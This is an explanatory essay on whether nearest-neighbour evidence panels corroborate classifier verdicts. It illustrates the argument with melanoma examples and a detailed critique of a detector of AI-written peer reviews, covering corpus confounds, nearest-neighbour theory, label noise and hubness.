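# Retrieved similar cases as evidence for human decision-makers: what they can and cannot corroborate

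## What retrieved cases are and what it would mean for them to confirm a verdict

A retrieved similar case is a past case that a computer system pulls from storage because it resembles the case awaiting a decision. Some decision-support systems show such cases to the decision-maker next to the output of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. A dermatologist, for instance, might see the word "melanoma" beside a photograph of a mole, and below it three older photographs, two labelled melanoma and one labelled benign. The verdict is the class that the classifier assigns to the new case, here melanoma. Each older photograph, together with the class somebody recorded for it, is a labelled case, and the evidence panel is the part of the screen that shows these cases.

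Designers often offer the panel as support for the verdict, reasoning that the classifier is probably right because the new mole looks like moles that turned out to be melanoma. Resemblance alone doesn't justify that inference, because the older photographs may resemble the new one in lighting, skin tone or camera, and that kind of resemblance may not make the verdict any more likely to be correct.

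### From a photograph to an evidence panel

The classifier first labels the photograph "melanoma", usually with a score between 0 and 1, say 0.85. A second program, the embedding model, turns the same photograph into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that is similar for items the model treats as alike. The system's builders have already run this model over every labelled case and stored the resulting embeddings in a collection called an index. The system searches the index by comparing the photograph's embedding with the stored ones.

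The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ when one draws them as arrows from the same point:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With two numbers per embedding, we can do the search by hand. Suppose the new mole has the embedding (3, 4) and the index holds five labelled cases.

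| Labelled case | Recorded class | Embedding | Cosine similarity to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | melanoma | (6, 8) | 1.00 |
| B | melanoma | (5, 12) | 0.97 |
| C | benign | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| D | benign | (12, 5) | 0.86 |
| E | benign | (4, −3) | 0.00 |

For case B, the cosine is (3×5 + 4×12) / (5×13) = 63/65, or about 0.97. Case A gets a perfect score even though its numbers are twice as large as the new mole's, because cosine depends only on direction. Many systems first scale every embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two embeddings is then 2 − 2cos, so choosing the cases with the highest cosine gives the same results as choosing those at the shortest distance.

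The nearest neighbours are the top k cases in this ranking, and the designer usually picks k. With k = 3, the panel shows A, B and C, a two-to-one majority for melanoma, but with k = 4 it shows a tie.

The search ranks cases by angle alone, without using their labels, which are returned with the cases. It always returns k cases, even if the index holds nothing much like the mole. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) warn in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of methods that explain models by example, that where the stored data are sparse, the retrieved cases can be far from the new one, which puts their relevance in doubt. The dermatologist sees the verdict, the photographs, the labels and perhaps the similarity scores, then decides whether to order a biopsy.

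### From case-based reasoning to retrieval-augmented generation

The idea is much older than embeddings. Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that developed in the 1980s, solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace it to Roger Schank's work on memory and how one situation reminds people of another. The first system they count as a case-based reasoner was CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. A group at the University of Texas then built PROTOS, for classification. At the University of Massachusetts, computer scientists and legal scholars built HYPO, which used precedents to construct arguments for both parties to a dispute instead of a single answer. In the standard cycle, a system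 retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution, revises that solution if it fails, and retains the result as a new case.

Aamodt and Plaza introduce case-based reasoning with the example of a physician whose patient reminds them of one seen two weeks earlier, and who reuses the earlier diagnosis. They mention in passing that the reminding must come from important symptoms rather than something like hair colour, but the whole method depends on this condition. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, states the underlying premise as a tenet about the world, that similar problems have similar solutions, and notes that it holds only when problems are described in the right way.

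Leake also gives a reason for the method that is unrelated to accuracy. A system is useful only if people accept its results, and past cases can give users "compelling support" for its conclusions. He also describes a simplified kind of system that retrieves and proposes a case, then leaves a human to adapt and evaluate it. The modern evidence panel is close to that design, with a classifier's verdict added.

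The other precursor is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a language model writes an answer from stored material that the system retrieves. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, indexed the passages by their embeddings, and trained a language model to answer questions with the best-matching passages added to its input. Later work combines the two approaches. Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues (2024), in *CBR-RAG*, retrieve past legal questions with their answers and supporting text and put them into a language model's prompt. Marom (2025), in *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, does something similar for cases that are not all text, first converting the non-text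 parts into words.

Embeddings changed how similarity is defined, which matters for the physician's condition. HYPO described cases by factors of legal significance, so a reader could inspect what counted as similar. An embedding model learns its own measure of similarity, with no written record of whether that measure reflects symptoms or hair colour.

Several fields now use or propose some form of the method:

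- In radiology, *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval* applies the four-step cycle to reference cases that image search finds.
- For fraud alerts, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, built a display of similar past transactions for analysts at a Dutch bank.
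- In content moderation, online platforms compare new uploads with material that their moderators have already removed.
- In the courts, arguing from similar cases is ordinary practice, as when Leake's tax lawyer defends a home-office deduction by pointing to clients who got one.
- In editorial screening, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, show journal editors the stored peer reviews that most resemble one under suspicion of being AI-written.

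### Three designs behind the same panel

A verdict with a few labelled neighbours underneath can come from three quite different machines, and the screen need not reveal which.

In the fraud display, the search for neighbours starts after the classifier has reached its verdict, so deleting the index would not change the verdict. The peer-review detector works the same way. Its builders call the retrieval step RAG, but no language model writes the verdict from the retrieved reviews. Because the search runs separately, the neighbours can contradict the classifier, which means they could add something to its verdict. They may still add nothing, because both programs may have learned from the same data and share the same blind spots.

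In other systems, the neighbours produce the verdict. Aamodt and Plaza describe the simplest version, in which the class of the most similar past case becomes the answer. When the system retrieves several cases, they vote. Showing these cases to a reader accurately explains where the verdict came from but adds no further support for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a view in the philosophy of science that evidence used to shape a hypothesis must not be counted again in its favour, since the hypothesis was bound to fit it. Similarly, a majority vote for melanoma will always come with a majority of melanoma neighbours. A reader who has seen only the verdict can still learn from the size of the majority, because a vote of three to nothing may be stronger than two to one, but this is a fuller report of the same evidence.

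The remaining design hands the neighbours to a language model, which then writes the verdict. Lewis and colleagues give the mathematics for their version. For an input $x$ and a possible answer $y$, with $z$ running over the retrieved passages,

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The probability of each answer is an average over the passages, with more weight given to those that match the input better. The answer can be a class, as in a test where the model classified claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it or not settled by it. Lewis and colleagues report 72.5 per cent accuracy with retrieval, against 64.0 per cent for a comparable language model without it, so the passages did change verdicts. But the model depends on the passages only partly. On a set of ordinary factual questions, it still answered 11.8 per cent correctly when no retrieved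 passage contained the answer, presumably from what it had learned in training. A reader who sees a verdict beside the passages used to produce it cannot tell how much of the agreement the passages themselves produced. This is even harder to tell when the prompt includes the old cases' answers, as in one version of the legal system, because the model can simply repeat them.

One way to tell the designs apart is to swap the labels in the index and rerun the case. The verdict will stay the same if the system reached it before the search, and will flip if it came from a vote among the retrieved cases' labels. A language model's verdict may stay the same or flip.

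### What corroboration requires

To corroborate a verdict is to make it more probable than it already was, given that the classifier had reached it. Write $H$ for the statement that the mole is a melanoma, $K$ for everything the dermatologist knows before looking at the neighbours, including the verdict and its score, and $E$ for what the panel shows. The panel corroborates the verdict if

$$P(H\mid E,K)>P(H\mid K)$$

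The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this confirmation as relevance and contrasts it with confirmation as firmness, which requires only that the hypothesis be more likely than not given the evidence. For example, a positive test for a very rare disease raises the probability of the disease but may still leave it low. With evidence panels, the opposite case is more likely to mislead people. If a verdict was 95 per cent likely before anyone saw the neighbours and is still 95 per cent likely afterwards, the neighbours have contributed nothing, but people can easily give them credit because they appear beside a verdict that deserves confidence.

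Whether evidence confirms a hypothesis depends on the background knowledge $K$. The encyclopedia article *Confirmation Theory* gives the example of a coin toss that lands heads. The toss confirms that both sides of the coin are heads if we already know that the two sides are the same, but not if we know that the coin is normal. Similarly, melanoma neighbours might be good evidence for a doctor who knows nothing else about the mole, but no evidence at all for a doctor who already has the classifier's verdict, if the classifier has used everything that the neighbours reflect.

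Suppose, for example, that a classifier calls 100 moles melanoma and 60 of them are. The panel agrees with the verdict for 50 of the 100, and 38 of those 50 are melanomas, so agreement raises the probability of melanoma from 60 to 76 per cent. The other 50 include 22 melanomas, so disagreement lowers it to 44 per cent. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence by comparing how often the panel agrees when the verdict is true with how often it agrees when the verdict is false. Agreement can support a verdict only if disagreement would count against it. A panel that agreed in all 100 cases would leave the probability at 60 per cent, however striking the photographs were. A designer who treats matching neighbours as support, but mismatched ones only as a sign that the case is unusual, breaks this rule.

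Weerts and colleagues come close to measuring corroboration in this sense. They trained classifiers on four datasets, including the bank's fraud data, and kept only the new cases that the classifiers flagged. They ranked these alerts both by the classifier's score and by the share of positive labels among the neighbours, which stood in for an analyst reading the panel. On three of the four datasets, including the fraud data, the neighbours mostly separated true alerts from false ones better than the score did. This is evidence that labelled neighbours can carry information about whether a verdict is right. But on the fraud data it typically took about 20 neighbours to beat the score, many more than the three in the mole example, and no human analyst was tested. The experiment also compared the two rankings without combining them, so it doesn't measure how much the neighbours would help a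 reader who already has the score.

A panel can be useful without corroborating anything. It can illustrate a class. A student can learn what "melanoma" covers from a few typical examples, and can do so just as well when the verdict on the mole at hand is wrong. A panel can also help to explain the model. Poché and colleagues describe methods that measure distance inside the classifier's own network, so the neighbours are cases that the classifier treats alike. If the classifier has treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, the neighbours may well be other photographs with rulers. They would explain the verdict very well but give no reason to believe it. Weerts and colleagues likewise say that understanding why a model made a prediction may not be enough to judge whether the prediction is correct.

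A panel can also reassure the user, and Poché and colleagues consider this part of its purpose, writing that similar examples should "comfort" the user with the model's decision. The usual questionnaires measure reassurance too. Four fraud analysts at the bank rated the display's usefulness at 5.64 out of 7 on average, which shows that they liked it but not whether they caught more fraud. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson asked 89 people to rate a system that predicted from the most similar past case whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. They chose the scenarios so that about half of the predictions would be wrong, and did not tell the participants which. No form of display was rated negatively overall. The errors affected the ratings, probably by lowering them, though the researchers did not commit to a direction. The least popular display added the closest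 case with the opposite outcome. People found this display less convincing than the nearest case alone and trusted the system less after seeing it, although the added case was the only item on the screen that could have counted against the prediction.

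## A worked case: labelled neighbours in a detector of AI-written peer reviews

Văduva and colleagues built their detector for journal editors. They write that the counts of human and AI reviews among the retrieved neighbours provide "a second line of evidence independent of the classifier". In their account, if the most similar stored reviews are mostly AI-written, this corroborates the classifier's prediction and should make the editor more confident in it. They also published a test of the retrieval step and a description of their corpus, so we can check how far the evidence supports this claim.

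### How the system reaches a verdict and finds neighbours

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first scores the suspect review from 0 to 1 on each of eight markers of style. These include how rigidly the text follows a template, how much it repeats its own phrasing, and how little of the reviewer's personal voice comes through. When Văduva and colleagues told the model in early trials that it was an expert in detecting AI-written reviews, it scored AI text near the top of the scale and human text near the bottom. They suspected that the model was recognising its own writing, so they reworded the instructions to avoid mentioning detection. The precaution was sensible, because the same model wrote 500 of the 2,000 AI reviews in their corpus.

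A classifier then uses the eight scores to classify each review as "human" or "AI-generated". The most accurate classifiers combine many decision trees, each of which sorts reviews by a series of cut-offs on the scores. Văduva and colleagues trained them on 70 per cent of 7,772 reviews and tested them on the remaining 2,332. XGBoost, a widely used program of this type, was right on 99.61 per cent of the test reviews. It classed 4 human reviews as AI-generated and 5 AI-generated reviews as human. Two other tree-based classifiers did equally well. Logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum of the scores, was right on 89.97 per cent and wrongly flagged 211 human reviews as AI-generated.

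A separate process finds the neighbours. A small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts the review's text into 384 numbers, and the system compares these with the embeddings of all 7,772 reviews in the corpus. It discards any stored review whose text is identical to the new one and keeps the five with the highest cosine similarity. The editor's report shows the closest three, each with its label, similarity score, source and first 200 characters, next to a count of human and AI matches.

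This design has two merits. The embedding model receives neither the marker scores nor the classifier's output, so the neighbours it retrieves can disagree with the classifier. Văduva and colleagues also say that a nearest neighbour from the opposite class may indicate a borderline case that deserves closer scrutiny, so a mismatch counts at least somewhat against the verdict.

The neighbours do not affect the report's overall assessment, which a fixed rule computes from the classifier's probability and the number of high marker scores. A review could therefore have five neighbours labelled human-written and still carry the system's highest warning, "STRONG indicators". The editor would have to notice the contradiction and decide how to interpret it.

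### The retrieval test

Văduva and colleagues tested the retrieval step by using 100 human and 100 AI reviews from the corpus as queries and looking at the labels of the reviews returned.

| | Human queries | AI queries |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest review has the same class as the query | 91% | 90% |
| Same-class reviews in the top five, on average | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Other-class reviews in the top five, on average | 0.3 | 1.0 |
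| Sum of the two averages | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mean cosine similarity of the nearest review | 0.675 | 0.666 |

The AI column adds up to five neighbours, as it should, but the human column adds up to 3.5, and the paper doesn't explain the shortfall. Duplicate texts are one possible cause. The search fetches six candidates and drops every one whose text matches the query exactly, which leaves five only if the query's text occurs once in the index. If the text of each human query occurred 2.5 times on average, counting the query itself, 3.5 neighbours would remain. This is a guess, but anyone could check it against the public corpus.

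About 91 per cent of the neighbours returned for human queries were human reviews, and about 80 per cent of those returned for AI queries were AI reviews. A random draw from this index would return mostly human reviews for either kind of query, so the result for AI queries shows that the embeddings separate the two classes to some extent. Văduva and colleagues conclude that the embedding space "naturally clusters reviews by origin" (human or AI). That conclusion holds only if the human and AI reviews don't differ in anything else that the embeddings capture.

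The test would have another limitation even with a perfect corpus. It compares the neighbours' labels with the query's true class, but an editor needs to know whether the neighbours can expose a wrong verdict. XGBoost made 9 errors in 2,332 reviews, so at that rate a sample of 200 would contain fewer than one error on average. The paper doesn't report the neighbours of the nine misclassified reviews, where a second line of evidence would have been most useful. Calculating how much the neighbours' agreement adds to a verdict requires data of this kind.

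### What the two classes contain

The human texts come from PeerRead, a public collection of papers and reviews that Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) assembled from several computer science conferences and describe in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*. The detector uses three of its sections. The largest by far is from the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. The other two, from the language-processing conferences ACL 2017 and CoNLL 2016, together supply 314 texts.

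Kang and colleagues count 1,304 official reviews of 427 papers in the ICLR section, or about three per paper. Văduva and colleagues took 5,458 texts from the same section, or about thirteen per paper, and describe all of them as peer reviews. The count of official reviews excludes public comments, authors' replies and the "metareviews" that announce the final decision, so the 4,154 extra texts are probably mostly of these kinds, perhaps with some duplicates. If so, about 72 per cent of the detector's human class consists of something other than distinct official reviews.

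*M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023), a general corpus for detecting machine-written text, also drew on PeerRead and reports a similarly large number, 5,798 human-written reviews of 586 papers. The three conferences in the detector's corpus also have 586 papers between them, and the detector's total of 5,772 reviews is 26 lower. The detector's builders excluded texts shorter than 50 characters, which may account for the gap. Both teams seem to have taken everything that the files list under reviews.

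Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025), in *Gen-Review*, had GPT-4o models review papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025. Between February and April 2025, they requested a positive, a negative and a neutral review of each paper. The detector's corpus includes 1,000 of the neutral reviews, which make up half of its AI class. The other half consists of reviews that imitate human style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 each wrote 500 of these, about ICLR submissions from the same collection.

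| | Human class | AI class |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 5,772 | 2,000 |
| Papers under review | CoNLL 2016, ACL 2017, ICLR 2017 | ICLR 2018–2025 |
| Time of writing | 2016–2017 | 2025 or later |
| Most common length | 100–300 words | 500–800 words |
| Texts per paper | about 10 | not stated |

Every text about a submission from 2018 or later has the label "AI-generated", and every text about an earlier one has the label "human". The gap in years between the two classes is often wide, since about half of the neutral reviews that Demetrio and colleagues collected concern submissions from 2024 and 2025. An embedding model that captured only the approximate date of the paper under review could therefore produce much of the agreement in the retrieval test.

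### How the neighbours could agree for the wrong reasons

Machine learning changed a great deal between 2017 and 2025, and so did the vocabulary of its reviews. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, embedded the abstracts of 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024. Their map of the embeddings shows generative adversarial networks (an older way of generating images) and recurrent neural networks (an older way of processing text) going out of fashion as diffusion models and large language models took over. The detector's index contains many human-written reviews similar to a 2017 review of a paper on recurrent networks, but very few similar to a review of a paper on diffusion models, because hardly anyone was submitting such papers in 2017.

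Embeddings pick up topics of this kind. González-Márquez and Kobak sorted the abstracts into 45 topics by their keywords, then predicted each abstract's topic by a vote among its ten nearest neighbours. With a larger model of the type that the detector uses, the predictions were right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for always guessing the most common topic. A method that only counts words reached 59.2 per cent, so shared vocabulary was enough to achieve most of this accuracy. These results are for abstracts, but reviews often begin by summarising the paper, and the embedding model may process little beyond that summary.

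The reason is that the model limits the length of its input. Its model card, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, says that it is an encoder for sentences and short paragraphs and that by default it cuts off text beyond 256 word pieces. A word piece is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, so 256 of them come to perhaps 200 words of technical English. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, Hugging Face user luciancap001 pointed out that one of the model's settings had changed to 512 while the documentation still gave 256. Even the higher limit would cut short many of the AI reviews. Văduva and colleagues don't mention changing the default.

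The neutral AI reviews open with a summary of the paper. Demetrio and colleagues found that this summary is typically 100–130 words long. At the default limit, it takes up half or more of the text the embedding model processes. The limit cuts off most of the reviewer's criticism, where one might expect human and AI reviews to differ most clearly.

An even simpler reason why the neighbours of a human-written text may share its label is that they concern the same paper. For an ICLR 2017 text, the index holds on average about twelve others on the same paper, all labelled "human". They use the same title, method names and datasets, so they could easily fill all five places. The system removes exact copies of the query but not other texts about its paper, even though it stores a paper identifier with each one. The effect is harder to assess for AI-written texts because Văduva and colleagues don't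 say whether the three models reviewed the same submissions.

The kind of text could also matter. If the human class includes thousands of author replies, many probably begin by thanking the reviewers, and their nearest neighbours would be other replies. The search would then find the right class by distinguishing replies from reviews. Length could have a similar effect, because the embedding covers all of a 150-word text, including its criticisms, but only the opening of a 700-word one. Nearly all the neutral AI reviews also recommend acceptance. Only 35 of about 27,000 in the full collection gave a score just below the acceptance threshold, whereas PeerRead's ICLR section covers more rejected papers than accepted ones.

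Văduva and colleagues did not test any of these explanations, so nobody knows how much of the agreement each accounts for. Authorship may account for a good part of it. The nearest neighbours had a mean similarity of only about 0.67, so most of them were not near-copies of the query.

A reviewer in 2026 might write a review of a paper on large language models without any help from AI. If topic drives the search, most of the review's neighbours will be AI-written, because almost all the stored reviews of such papers are, and an editor could wrongly condemn the review as a result. The retrieval test could not have revealed this risk to current reviewers, because all 100 of its human-written queries came from 2016–2017 conferences.

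The classifier might well make the same mistake, because it learned from the same corpus. One of its markers is how closely a review follows a template with labelled sections. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, note that the review templates of the two conferences they studied, ICLR and NeurIPS, "have evolved significantly over time". A review written on a modern form may therefore score higher on this marker than one from 2017. XGBoost relied little on this marker, but the marker's scores rose and fell closely with those for repetition, on which XGBoost relied heavily. The random split also puts reviews of the same paper in both the training and test sets, and both sets have the same gap in dates. The 99.61 per cent accuracy measures how well the classifier separates the two collections of human and AI reviews, which may be easier than separating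 human from AI reviews of the same recent papers.

So the two programs are independent, as claimed, in how they compute but not in the data they use. If the age of a review misleads both programs, the neighbours will agree with a wrong verdict.

### Comparing reviews of the same paper

Other researchers have built corpora that remove most of these differences. Yu and colleagues paired human and AI reviews of the same papers and, for their main experiments, used only human reviews from before the release of ChatGPT. They gave the models the relevant year's review template and matched each AI review's recommendation to that of a human review. Their detection method, Anchor, also uses similarity. A language model writes a fresh review of the manuscript, and Anchor flags the suspect review if the cosine similarity between the two reviews' embeddings exceeds a threshold. Human and AI reviews of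 a manuscript share its topic, so the topic alone can't explain a difference in their similarity to the fresh review.

Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, tested Anchor on their own corpus of human and AI reviews of 800 papers from 2021 and 2022. Anchor caught 54.1 per cent of the AI reviews at a threshold that wrongly flagged only one human review in a thousand. This is the best evidence that the approach behind the detector's panel can work, because it shows that similarity between whole reviews still carries information about authorship when the topic is the same. But the result doesn't transfer directly, because Anchor compares a review with an AI review of the same manuscript, while the panel compares it with reviews of other papers, some of them nearly a decade older.

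Duarte and colleagues' own method caught 76.0 per cent at the same rate of false alarms. It splits each review into separate claims, leaves out those that only restate the paper's contents, and compares the remaining evaluations, suggestions and questions with those in three AI reviews of the same paper. The AI reviews give the paper the same score as the suspect review, so a human review doesn't look machine-like just because it is favourable. Duarte and colleagues put all the reviews of any one paper in either the training set or the test set.

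The builders of the peer-review detector could have run a similar check with data they already had. Demetrio and colleagues also collected 124,615 human reviews of the papers in their corpus, about 35,000 of them from 2018–2022, when they consider it safe to assume that people wrote them. They could replace the PeerRead texts with these reviews, draw the AI reviews from the same papers, exclude every neighbour that concerns the query's own paper, and run the 200 queries again. If about 90 per cent of the nearest neighbours still had the right class, topic and date could no longer explain the agreement. A large drop would mean that much of the original agreement came from the makeup of the corpus.

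### Editors and the panel

Văduva and colleagues list "human-centered validation" among the practical requirements that their system addresses, but no editor took part in their reported experiments. It is therefore unknown whether the panel helps editors catch AI-written reviews, whether a mismatch makes them look more closely, or whether three matching labels make them more willing to accuse an innocent reviewer. The previews are unlikely to prevent that last mistake, because 200 characters is only about 30 words, which is enough to recognise what a paper is about but rarely enough to judge whether a person or an AI wrote the review.

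## What the labels of the nearest cases measure

When 200 characters aren't enough for an editor to tell who wrote a review, the editor has little to go on except how many neighbours have each label. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied how to use such counts to estimate how common a class is among similar cases. Their results show how much evidence a majority of matching labels provides and what can distort it.

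### The vote as an estimate

Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability that a case with embedding $x$ belongs to class $c$. Nobody knows this probability, but the share of neighbours with the label $c$ is an estimate of it:

$$\hat p_c(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of the $i$-th nearest case, and the bracket counts 1 if that label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. For the mole with three neighbours, two of them melanomas, the estimate is 67 per cent. A common variant gives each neighbour a weight $w_i$ that shrinks with distance:

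$$\hat p_c(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mathbf{1}[y_i=c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}$$

The result depends on the choice of weights. Using the cosine similarities (1.00, 0.97 and 0.96) as weights barely changes the estimate for the mole. If each weight is instead one divided by the distance, case A alone determines the estimate, because its distance from the new mole is zero.

With so few neighbours, the estimate is noisy. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) note in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* that the noise shrinks only with the square root of $k$, the number of neighbours. For five neighbours, the standard deviation can reach 22 percentage points. If a class made up only 55 per cent of the cases in a region, all five neighbours would have its label one time in twenty. Three out of three would have it equally often if the class made up 37 per cent, so all three neighbours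 can share a label that is in the minority in their region.

Taking more neighbours reduces the noise but includes cases from further away. The $k$ nearest of $n$ stored cases fill a region that holds about $k/n$ of all cases, and the vote estimates the average probability over that region rather than the probability at $x$. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta show that this averaging does harm mainly near the boundary between two classes, where it can change which class has the majority. Far from the boundary, the majority can stay the same despite a lot of averaging. But people most need help with cases near the boundary.

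### What unlimited data would guarantee

The best-known result in this area concerns a vote with a single voter. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, considered a rule that gives each new case the label of its nearest neighbour. Let $R$ be the lowest error rate that any rule could achieve from the same features. For two classes and unlimited data, they proved that

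$$R\;\le\;R_{\text{one neighbour}}\;\le\;2R(1-R)$$

If the best possible rule is wrong 10 per cent of the time, copying the label of the nearest case is wrong at most 18 per cent of the time.

The proof assumes unlimited data, so the nearest neighbour is close enough to the new mole to have the same probability $p$ of being a melanoma. Their labels are like two tosses of one biased coin, and they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. The one-neighbour rule errs when they differ. The best possible rule names the likelier class and errs with probability $r$, the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so the one-neighbour rule errs with probability $2r(1-r)$. If $R$ is the best rule's average error over all moles, the one-neighbour rule's average error is at most $2R(1-R)$.

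More neighbours bring the error closer to $R$. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Bloch, 2020) gives an upper bound on the error of $R(1+\sqrt{2/k})$ with $k$ neighbours, which is about 16 per cent when $k$ is five and $R$ is 10 per cent.

This theorem supports an evidence panel much less than it might seem to. $R$ is the lowest error achievable from the embedding, so it may be high if the embedding has lost the information that separates the classes. The theorem also requires the stored cases and the new one to come from the same population, and it describes a limit that real indexes may be far from. Bloch calls this last problem the "big catch", because the nearest neighbour may be very far away, particularly when the embedding has many dimensions.

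Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh, in *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier*, calculated how fast the error approaches its limit. With $M$ stored cases and $d$ dimensions, the excess over the limit shrinks in proportion to $M^{-2/d}$. In two dimensions, doubling the number of cases halves the excess. Halving it takes 32 times as many cases in ten dimensions, and about $6 \times 10^{57}$ times as many in 384, the length of the peer-review detector's embeddings. Even this rate holds only if class probabilities change smoothly from one point to the next, so the mathematics also depends on Leake's tenet that similar problems have similar solutions. Without this condition, Snapp and colleagues point out, convergence can be arbitrarily slow even in one dimension.

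The figure for 384 dimensions is almost certainly too pessimistic for real text, which doesn't vary in 384 independent ways. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) observe that searches over long embeddings work well in practice, although classical theory predicts that the nearest and farthest cases will be almost equally distant. They give conditions under which the nearest cases remain distinguishable from the rest. But even when a search reliably finds the nearest cases, those cases may belong to the wrong class. If reviews varied in just 20 independent ways, halving the excess error would still take about a thousand times as many reviews.

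### The makeup of the index

In the detector's index, 74.3 per cent of the reviews are labelled "human". Five reviews drawn at random would have a human majority 89 per cent of the time. Three random reviews would all be labelled human 41 per cent of the time, but all labelled AI-written less than 2 per cent of the time. A human majority is therefore weak evidence in this index, while an AI majority is much less likely to occur by chance.

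An AI majority can still mislead, because the editor's incoming reviews may contain a different share of AI-written ones. If the reviews within each class are otherwise alike in the two places, the correction is a matter of odds:

$$\text{odds at the journal}=\text{odds among neighbours}\times\frac{\text{AI-to-human ratio at the journal}}{\text{AI-to-human ratio in the index}}$$

Suppose four of five neighbours are AI-written, which makes the odds 4 to 1, and one in twenty of the journal's reviews is AI-written. The ratio of AI-written to human-written reviews is 0.053 at the journal and 0.347 in the index, so the odds fall to about 0.6 to 1. The probability that the review is AI-written is then 38 per cent, not the 80 per cent the panel shows. To make this correction, an editor needs at least a rough idea of how common AI-written reviews are at the journal.

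### Five labels that count as fewer

The noise figures for a vote assume that each neighbour is a separate observation. Neighbours that are near-copies of one another, or that come from one source, tend to share a label for reasons unrelated to the new case. If $r$ is the correlation between their labels, $k$ votes are worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent ones. Five votes with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7. Enlarging the panel barely helps, since 50 such votes still count as less than 2.

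When votes have a correlation of 1, any number of them counts as one vote. In the detector's index, five neighbours that all discuss the same ICLR 2017 submission are close to one observation shown five times. In dermatology, several photographs of one patient's mole would have the same effect.

### Labels that are wrong

Recorded labels may be mistaken. Suppose that a share $q$ of the neighbours truly belong to class $c$ and that a share $e$ of all labels are flipped at random. The share that appears on the panel is, on average,

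$$q_{\text{shown}}=q(1-e)+(1-q)e$$

If 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, true agreement of 90 per cent appears as 82 per cent, and five neighbours that all belong to one class have matching labels only 59 per cent of the time. Random errors pull the vote towards an even split, so a panel looks less certain than it should. A builder who knows the error rate can correct for this on average by solving the equation for $q$.

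Systematic errors are more dangerous because they can leave agreement high. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which Văduva and colleagues cite, found that at least 15.8 per cent of reviews at ICLR 2024 involved AI assistance. Suppose someone added the ICLR 2024 reviews to the detector's index and labelled them all "human". If the AI-assisted ones resemble each other, they would be each other's neighbours, all with the same wrong label, and a new AI-assisted review could get five "human" votes out of five. The detector's human texts date from 2016 and 2017, which makes their labels much safer but leaves a gap in dates between the classes.

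### Cases that turn up everywhere

Data with many dimensions often contains hubs, which are cases that are neighbours of very many others. If each case in an index is used in turn as a query for its $k$ nearest neighbours, a case appears in $k$ lists on average, but hubs appear in far more and many cases appear in none. Points close to the average of all the embeddings tend to become hubs. *NeighborRetr* (2025) finds the same pattern in caption-image search, where many images rarely appear in the top 15 results for any caption.

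*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (Nielsen and Hansen, 2023) reports an extreme example from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. Of the 268 blank texts in the collection, ten each appeared among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 100 other texts, while 252 appeared in no list. Ties probably explain most of this. Blank texts should have identical embeddings, so a search for ten neighbours has to pick from hundreds of equally close texts and may keep returning the same ten. An evidence panel could likewise show the same few cases repeatedly if its index contains many duplicates.

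Hubs can also make votes less accurate. Nielsen and Hansen tested all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which is closely related to the detector's embedding model. On the discussion posts, a vote among neighbours gave the wrong topic 32.4 per cent of the time. After they transformed the embeddings and distances to reduce hubs, the error rate fell to 30.0 per cent. The transformation brought no clear gain on two other collections, which had few hubs to begin with. Nielsen and Hansen caution that it also corrects another fault in the embeddings, so the reduction in hubs may not account for the whole improvement.

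The main danger for a panel of retrieved cases is a mislabeled hub, a stored case that comes up for many queries, because it adds the same wrong vote to every panel on which it appears. Builders can look for hubs by running a large batch of queries and counting how often each stored case comes up, then check the labels of the most frequent ones.

### Neighbours that are not near

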